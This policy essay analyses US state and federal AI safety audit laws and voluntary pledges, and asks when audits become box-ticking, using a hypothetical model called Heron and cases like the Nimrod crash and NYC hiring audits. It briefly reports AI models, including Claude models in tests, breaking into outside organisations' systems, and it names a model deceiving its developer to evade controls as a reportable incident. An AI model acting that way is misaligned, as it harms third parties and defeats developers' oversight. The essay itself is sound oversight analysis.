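The duty to follow the framework makes a company's promises enforceable. A developer that ignores its own framework can be fined up to $1 million in California. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), New York can fine a company up to $3 million for repeat violations. But the company still writes its own promises, so Heron's developer could comply with both laws even with a biology threshold of 95%.

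State officials also need a way to find out about breaches. They receive incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. California protects employees who report problems, but New York's law does not. None of these measures would have revealed the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters while it lasted, because the company didn't know about it either.

An auditor might have found the gap, but neither California's law nor New York's requires an audit of a developer's compliance (Cooley, 2026). California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

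### The first year of SB 53

In *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, November 2026), Singer and colleagues look at SB 53 a year after it passed and see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait, so California asks companies to disclose what they know.

During that year, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. These events show that the danger is real, but they provide little evidence about whether the law reduces it.

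Singer and colleagues want California to build its capacity for evaluation and assessment, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also think a lot depends on early choices about which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort incident reports. One author has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California agency that receives the incident reports, and a project adviser to OpenAI.

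The concern about incidents seems well founded. In Illinois, whose definitions closely follow California's, a company must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Catastrophic harm can also be reportable, as can a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. When Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, nobody was hurt and the models targeted outsiders, not Anthropic, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report the incidents under this definition. Someone could also steal Heron's weights without triggering a duty to report it, whereas the EU code gives signatories five days to report such a theft.

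### What the Illinois audit covers

Illinois added the audit requirement late. The synopsis of the Illinois General Assembly's first *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a February bill, listed a framework, incident reports and fines but no audit. In May, senators put a version with an audit into another bill, SB 315. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

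The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires audits only of developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue would not need an audit, however capable its model was.

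The developer must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with Section 10 of the law. That section contains the duties to publish and follow a framework, report on new models, and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
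- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority;
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

The words "substantially" and "material" let the auditor ignore trivial breaches. A developer that finished a round of tests three days late would probably still pass. The assessment of internal controls could reveal more. For example, the auditor could ask Heron's developer why a launch manager was able to waive a condition set by the release committee.

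The auditor gets access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't expressly mention interviews or access to the developer's systems. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a developer that wanted a narrow audit could offer only documents.

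### Who the auditor answers to

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The law forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic could not hire Goodfire as its auditor if it still owns part of the company, but OpenAI could. The law doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether METR's free use of Anthropic's models would count as one. The law also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

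An auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for financial accounts, but AI evaluators have little comparable guidance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls assessing AI systems an open technical and policy challenge.

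Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Where possible, it must describe what it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep a copy. In this respect, Illinois officials will see less than the EU's AI Office, which normally gets developers' risk reports unredacted.

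Illinois can fine a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.005% of that, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%, or $600 million. Bad publicity may worry such a company more than the Illinois fine.

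The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first published report could appear well after that date.

### Compliance or adequacy?

The Illinois audit mostly checks whether the developer complied with its own framework. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and internal use, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. An auditor would have to confirm that Heron's developer had a threshold and applied it, but wouldn't have to confirm that the threshold protected anyone.

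Cooley takes a broader view and expects companies to have to substantiate their judgements about catastrophic risk and demonstrate that their safeguards work. The text supports this only in part. A framework must describe how the developer reviews "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The auditor therefore has to check that the review took place, but doesn't have to repeat it.

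Checking compliance with the ban on misleading statements may require the auditor to go further. A statement doesn't break the ban if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose Heron's developer publishes Team A's verdict of "very low" while its files contain Team B's estimate, which is 33 times higher, and no reply to it. The auditor would have to judge whether publishing "very low" was reasonable, which means examining the reasoning behind it.

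This would still not be an adequacy review. The developer could honestly publish Team B's estimate, call the risk "moderate" and release Heron anyway. Nothing in the law would let the auditor fail the developer for accepting too much risk.

Cooley also warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators", and suggests that they review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. This is ordinary legal advice, but if it led a developer to make Team B send its objections through the legal department, the auditor might never see them.

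### Deciding who may audit

Illinois requires audits but doesn't specify who is licensed to do them. California has started with rules for auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by an advocacy group that testified on the California bills. SB 813 asks a state agency to bring together working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

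Neither measure requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. But they could improve the Illinois audits, since a firm that wanted work in both states would have a reason to meet California's standards. An organisation such as METR, which has been reluctant to call its work auditing, would need to check whether the register applies to its reviews.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study licensing for these organisations and recommend a law, so legislators may have a bill to consider early in 2027.

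### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill developed one part of a broader draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the Great American AI Act. It would create two levels of audit:

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
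| Revenue over the past three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Review | Compliance audit | Compliance audit and adequacy assessment |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly audit; assessment reports at least every six months |
| Reviewer | Any competent third party without a financial interest | For the assessment, an organisation with a federal licence |

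Much of the wording on compliance audits in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) matches that of the Illinois law, but the bill would also expressly give auditors access to staff and systems. Its revenue threshold is much lower than Illinois's, so it would cover some rich start-ups that the Illinois law doesn't, but not those with almost no revenue.

The licensed organisation would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This adequacy review is difficult because the result can depend on whose risk estimate is used. Suppose an attack using Heron would do $10 billion of harm. Team B estimates that Heron adds $200 million of expected harm a year, while Team A estimates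 $6 million. If hospitals and other customers gain $100 million a year from the model, it passes on Team A's estimate and fails on Team B's.

The organisation would therefore have to decide between the two teams, and then put a value on lives and on new drugs. Heron's head of research and head of safeguards couldn't agree on that trade-off. Congress would in effect be asking a private organisation to settle it, although federal officials would approve its methods when granting the licence.

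Under the bill, these organisations would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate changes first. If an official thought a redaction went too far, an under secretary of commerce could read the full report and decide. An organisation would have a reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But the developer would still choose which licensed organisation to hire, and hardly anyone could sue the organisation for missing a catastrophic risk.

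If one of these organisations found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The Illinois law includes no comparable power.

The federal bill's main drawback is that it would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this clause. The Office of Rep. Obernolte argues that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. State attorneys general could still receive reports and sue under the federal law. But if the Commerce Department were slow to license anyone, the adequacy assessments could not start until it did, and states couldn't require their own audits in the meantime.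 Illinois avoids duplication less drastically, by letting a developer comply through a federal law that requires equivalent audits.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill beyond its introduction and referral to committee on 23 July, and it will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump opposes federal legislation. OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first endorsement of a federal audit mandate.

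### The pledge at the White House

The federal government also has voluntary arrangements with developers. An executive order of 2 June led to a framework under which officials review frontier systems, but the government hadn't published the framework by September. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it, since outsiders can't interpret a review if its rules are secret.

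On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, set up internal controls, have outsiders assess those controls, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement.

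The agreement had no deadlines at first. In early December the companies agreed to some with a White House task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

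A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it had any standards to audit against. That may be useful if the auditor comments on the drafts, but the auditor would then be checking standards it had helped write. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract and never produce an audit.

The most detailed criticism comes from Desai (2026), who objects in *Schellman CEO* that the commitment doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one could hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. The article discloses that Schellman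 sells accredited AI assurance, so the firm would profit from stricter rules.

A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar request in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which argues that a credible market would also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both firms have an interest in rules that would exclude cheaper competitors. But anyone can check Desai's main point by reading the commitment, and Gujarat's experience suggests that the missing rules matter.

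Supporters of the pledge have a partial answer. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the pledge as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but accepts that it leaves questions open. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a start. The pledge should also put auditors under contract a year before the Illinois duty begins. Detailed rules written now might favour firms with more expertise in paperwork than in models.

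That is a reasonable case for leaving the auditors' methods open for now, but a much weaker one for leaving out conflicts of interest, which the companies could disclose without any agreed method for testing AI. When each company signs its contract this month, it could publish the auditor's name, the scope of the work, the fee and any other business it has with the auditor.

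## When an audit becomes box-ticking

Box-ticking means meeting the form of a requirement without serving its purpose. A company can publish its auditor's name and fee, pass an audit every year and still judge risks no better than before. Suppose two senior managers at Heron's developer must review every risk report before a release to catch mistakes. The auditor finds two signatures on each report and records a pass, but the managers could have signed the reports without opening them.

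This suggests that an auditor can recognise box-ticking by asking, for each check, whether the evidence would be the same if the requirement had failed in its purpose. If so, passing the check doesn't show that the requirement worked. The managers' written questions would be better evidence than their signatures, because a manager who hadn't read the report could still have signed it but would have had little to ask.

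A high pass rate alone doesn't show that an audit has become box-ticking. Developers may fix problems because they know an auditor is coming, and nearly all of them will then pass an audit that works well.

### Four causes

Auditors may check whatever is easy to check, even if it is irrelevant. An auditor can find out within an hour how many of Heron's engineers have finished a safety course, but might need weeks of interviews to learn whether those engineers would report a problem to a manager who didn't want to hear it. An audit can cover the course and omit the reporting even when everyone acts in good faith.

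A good measure can lose its meaning once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Hours of red teaming might be a fair sign of how thoroughly a developer tests its models, as long as nobody is trying to raise the number. If the board demands 500 hours per model, managers can meet the target by paying junior testers to repeat the same attacks.

Standards can become outdated before anyone revises them. Heron's 200 laboratory questions might separate weak models from dangerous ones this year, but in two years every new model may score over 95%. An auditor's confirmation that staff ran the test would then no longer matter.

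Finally, an audit may protect the company more than the public. A developer that expects lawsuits may want a document to show that it took reasonable care. It can get one without publishing anything false, by choosing a narrow scope and a lenient auditor and by keeping unwelcome findings private.

These causes need different remedies. New questions would fix Heron's outdated test, but they wouldn't help if the developer was hiding the results.

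### Power's *The Audit Society*

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, wrote the best-known account of how auditing goes wrong, *The Audit Society* (1997). The book is mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools, universities and local government.

Power argues that auditors can't watch every operation or lesson, so they check the organisation's own systems for controlling quality. The organisation then has to make itself auditable by producing targets, records and sign-offs, whether or not these help its work. The audit reassures people, but it is hard to say what it achieved. If a scandal follows, he says, people usually demand more auditing instead of asking whether auditing works.

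He described two ways this can go wrong. In decoupling, the organisation sets up a unit to deal with auditors while everyone else carries on as before. At Heron's developer, a compliance office would keep the files tidy and Teams A and B would never hear from it. In colonisation, the audit changes the work itself, often for the worse. Team B might stop recording its doubts, or choose tests that give clear-cut numbers because auditors find them easier to follow.

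Power relied more on argument and examples than on measurement, so the book can't show how often audits fail in these ways. But his starting point applies directly to AI, because a process audit largely checks a company's own controls, especially when the auditor relies on documents alone.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems had already prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet with a team at the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had acted as the independent adviser.

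Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review and published it in October 2009. He concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger that the safety case should have exposed. The safety case did cover that part of the aircraft, but the people responsible had wrongly rated the danger tolerable.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for more than thirty years. The people writing the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE presented its work as complete in 2004, although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". It did not tell the ministry how many hazards were in either group. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

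An auditor with a checklist could have passed all this, because there was a list of hazards, a meeting to accept the work and an independent adviser's approval. Haddon-Cave criticised safety-case audits for looking at process and not substance. But a better process audit might have caught the problem without any expertise in fuel systems, since an auditor only had to count the open hazards and ask why the work was considered finished.

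Haddon-Cave also thought safety cases had become too long and too remote from the people who operated the equipment. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to encourage the people writing them to look for danger instead of arguing that there was none. Anthropic's term "risk report" may help for a similar reason, though a risk report can also become mere paperwork.

### Hiring software in New York

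Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly independent audit of any software they use that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

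For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students searched in autumn 2023 and spent up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

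These numbers don't mean that 95% of employers broke the law. Many may not use such software, and the law largely lets employers decide whether their software counts. Two employers can use the same program but have different duties if one gives its score more weight. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered an email about their findings, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample was also mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that applicants receive only after applying.

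Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the level that American regulators treat as a rough sign of possible discrimination. The software may have been that fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many systems on the market fall below 0.8. Several of the auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios under 0.8 for two groups, although it may have done so because it stopped using the software in New York.

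Box-ticking seems to have several causes here. The law doesn't require a ratio of 0.8 or any other result, but an employer that publishes a ratio below 0.8 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, so it has a reason to publish only good results. The audits also cover race and sex but not age, even though the first American settlement over bias in hiring software, in 2023, was about age. And employers left out 20% of the ratios, many of them for indigenous groups, because the city's rules allow them to omit groups that are too small.

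The city wasn't checking the audits well either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an investigation covering the law's first two years by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department in charge.

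City officials had a workbook for these reviews and access to technical experts, but used neither. The city has now agreed, two years late, to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with companies and demonstrations of their software.

The law may also have done some good. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for New York jobs. The researchers think the law is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. But because of null compliance, nobody can tell whether discrimination has fallen.

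### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to AI safety law, because it requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce broad risks to society. They must also pay for yearly audits. Large accounting firms such as EY and KPMG did most of the first audits, which came out in late 2024.

Auditors gave several large platforms negative opinions. They reach a conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform must then explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so.

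The audits were weaker on the duties that matter most for a comparison with AI. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a contact point or explains its decisions to users. Judging whether its measures against a risk to elections are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the act requires, is much harder because there is no agreed standard. Auditors often relied on the platform's own interpretation of such terms, and some gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Heron's auditor would face the same difficulty in judging whether a safety margin was "appropriate". The reports also can't show whether people are safer, since a platform could fix every finding without reducing harm to its users by much.

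### Factories that had to make plans

There is better evidence that rules about management can change results. In the 1990s, 14 American states, including Massachusetts, required factories to plan how they would use or release fewer toxic chemicals. The laws didn't set limits or prescribe equipment.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared changes at just over 31,000 factories across the country, some in states with planning laws and some in states without them. Factories under the laws cut their releases by more and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report that a companion study by Bennear found that factories under the laws cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable factories.

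This is encouraging, but factories report their own releases, so better figures may partly reflect changes in how they report. Measuring releases in total pounds also gives mild and very poisonous chemicals equal weight. And states that pass planning laws may differ from other states in ways that would have reduced pollution anyway.

A later study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011), partly supports Bennear's result. It followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and found that state pollution-prevention programmes cut the average factory's yearly releases by 11% to 15%. These programmes mostly offered technical help, training, grants and awards, though some charged fees or penalised factories that didn't report. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when states help factories than of what happens when they make factories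 plan.

It also raises two problems for research of this kind. Chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act make up about half of the releases by weight, and the federal data often label them wrongly, so researchers may credit a planning law with cuts that the Clean Air Act caused. The second problem is that factories learn from others in their industry. If a plant in a state without a programme copies a plant in a state with one, comparing the two will make the programme look less effective than it is.

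One result matters particularly for AI. Fees and penalties changed releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories. Those whose customers required them to have management systems reported improvements in energy use, recycling and spills, but no significant difference in other respects. About 300 companies joined a voluntary federal programme for metal finishers, but many of their improvements had come before it began. In food safety, Coglianese and Crum cite research that found fewer illnesses after planning rules came in, but add that success is "never guaranteed".

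Coglianese and Nash warn that without better incentives or a change in managers' attitudes, companies may "go through the motions". They conclude that rules on management are worth using but too unreliable to be the main form of environmental protection.

### What this means for AI

Critics say that process audits lend credibility to companies that set their own limits. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that audits without clear standards can provide false assurance. If Heron's developer sets its threshold at 95% and an auditor finds full compliance, a hospital that reads the headline may conclude that experts have found Heron safe. The company would gain trust without reducing any risk. Homewood and colleagues accept that an inaccurate compliance review could create a false sense of security, but in this example an accurate review would create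 one too.

Defenders answer that nobody can measure results for rare catastrophes. Coglianese and Crum argue that when harms are hidden or hard to specify, rules on management may be the only practical option.

The defenders are right about the missing measure, but its absence doesn't show that process audits work, and it makes the pollution studies less reassuring. Researchers could tell that planning laws helped only because they had figures for releases, and the penalties in Bui and Kapon's study worked only where regulators could monitor the chemicals. Nobody can monitor the risk of an AI catastrophe in a comparable way.

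Auditors can still measure results without waiting for a catastrophe. They can record how long incidents go undetected, how often outside testers get past a filter, and how much scores rise when someone else reruns a developer's tests. If these figures stay poor while the developer passes every audit, the audits are probably box-ticking.

The factory evidence also suggests that audits will prompt small improvements more often than large ones. Planning laws can help companies find changes they would otherwise have missed, and companies readily adopt those that also save money. But many experts at the conference behind Coglianese and Nash's article thought the largest environmental gains needed big investments or a new business strategy, which planning alone rarely brings. A process audit might likewise persuade Heron's developer to spend a week of an engineer's time closing a gap in its filter,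 but is much less likely to persuade the company to delay a new model for six months.

The critics have a good case against audits that only report that a company passed its own rules. Their case is weaker when an audit finds specific mistakes, because fixing a mistake such as a broken filter protects people no matter who wrote the rules.

### Five proposed remedies

Brundage and colleagues, who warn that AI audits could become a "checkbox exercise", propose letting auditors choose their own criteria and follow up on unexpected problems. An auditor examining Heron's risk report could then investigate contractors' accounts after hearing that the filter didn't cover them. This would help with irrelevant criteria and outdated standards.

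But auditors can also use their freedom to do less. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules already let auditors decide how they get access to the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. An auditor who wants repeat business could make the easiest choice each time. A minimum list of checks that auditors can add to but not shorten would be safer. The contract should also set aside paid time for additions, since otherwise each added check would reduce the auditor's profit.

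Homewood and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. The improvement is useful if it lasts, but misleading if it ends when the auditor leaves. Unannounced checks would help when staff behave better for a visit. They were part of the package that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

Suppose Heron's filter is off on one day in ten, and staff always switch it on for announced visits. An auditor who gives notice will never catch the problem. Twelve unannounced checks on random days would catch it about 72% of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). Asking for the logs from twelve random past days would cost less, and would work just as well if nobody can alter them. Surprise visits help much less with auditing judgements. A developer makes only a few release decisions a year, and an auditor wouldn't learn whether the threshold was sensible by arriving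 unannounced.

Auditors could also check both whether a company follows its rules and whether those rules protect anyone. Reviewing the rules themselves is the most direct remedy for irrelevant criteria. A reviewer doing this for the Nimrod safety case would have had to consider whether the hazard ratings were right, and one in New York could have said that a ratio of 0.6 was bad.

The main difficulty is the lack of an agreed standard, as the platform audits showed. If reviewers respond by writing a scoring sheet, companies will learn to score well on it, and the adequacy review will become box-ticking too. Reviewers could reduce this danger by explaining in writing why a threshold is or isn't good enough, so that other experts can challenge their reasoning. They should also look at how the company applies its rules, because it is harder for a company to tailor its practice to a scoring sheet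 than to tailor a document.

Comparing past risk ratings with later events would test a developer's judgement more directly than any review of its files. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of good judgement, as the Nimrod's thirty years of successful flying showed, so the auditor has to use smaller events. Suppose Heron's developer made 20 predictions last year, each with 90% confidence, and only 14 came true. The predictions covered matters such as how many serious incidents it would find and how soon someone would get past the filter. If its confidence was justified and the predictions were independent, the chance of 14 or fewer coming true was only about 1%. The auditor would have good reason to doubt the developer's confidence in other matters.

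This remedy requires few resources and would work even if the company wrote impressive reports. But a developer that knew auditors would score its predictions could choose easy ones, another example of Goodhart's law, so the auditor should write some of the questions. A good record of predicting small incidents would be only weak evidence that a developer can predict catastrophes, which may happen in ways that no small incident reveals. A bad record would be more informative, because a company that can't predict how often its filter fails probably can't predict the consequences either.

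These remedies will achieve little unless a bad finding has consequences. New York's law sets penalties of up to $1,500 a day, which Wright and colleagues calculate as at most $547,500 a year. Suppose an employer's audit shows a ratio of 0.7, and its lawyers see a 10% chance of a $2 million lawsuit if it publishes, for an expected cost of $200,000. If the city catches one violation in seventeen, the employer saves money by breaking the law, because hiding the audit has an expected cost of at most about $32,000.

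An AI law should therefore make hiding a bad finding more expensive than admitting one. Illinois's fines may be too small to do this. A delayed launch, one of the consequences Homewood and colleagues consider, would probably cost Heron's developer more than the fines, and the company could end the delay by fixing the problem.

Severe consequences give companies another reason to write vague promises, and an auditor may hesitate to report a finding that would stop a launch. It makes sense to reserve launch delays for failures that affect a safeguard or a release decision, and to require only a dated plan to fix lesser ones.

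Customers and insurers could put pressure on developers without a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence, and that they specify insurance against AI risks. A developer with poor findings might then lose contracts or pay higher premiums. This would work only if buyers and insurers read the findings. If they asked only whether an audit had taken place, a developer could satisfy them with the narrowest audit available.
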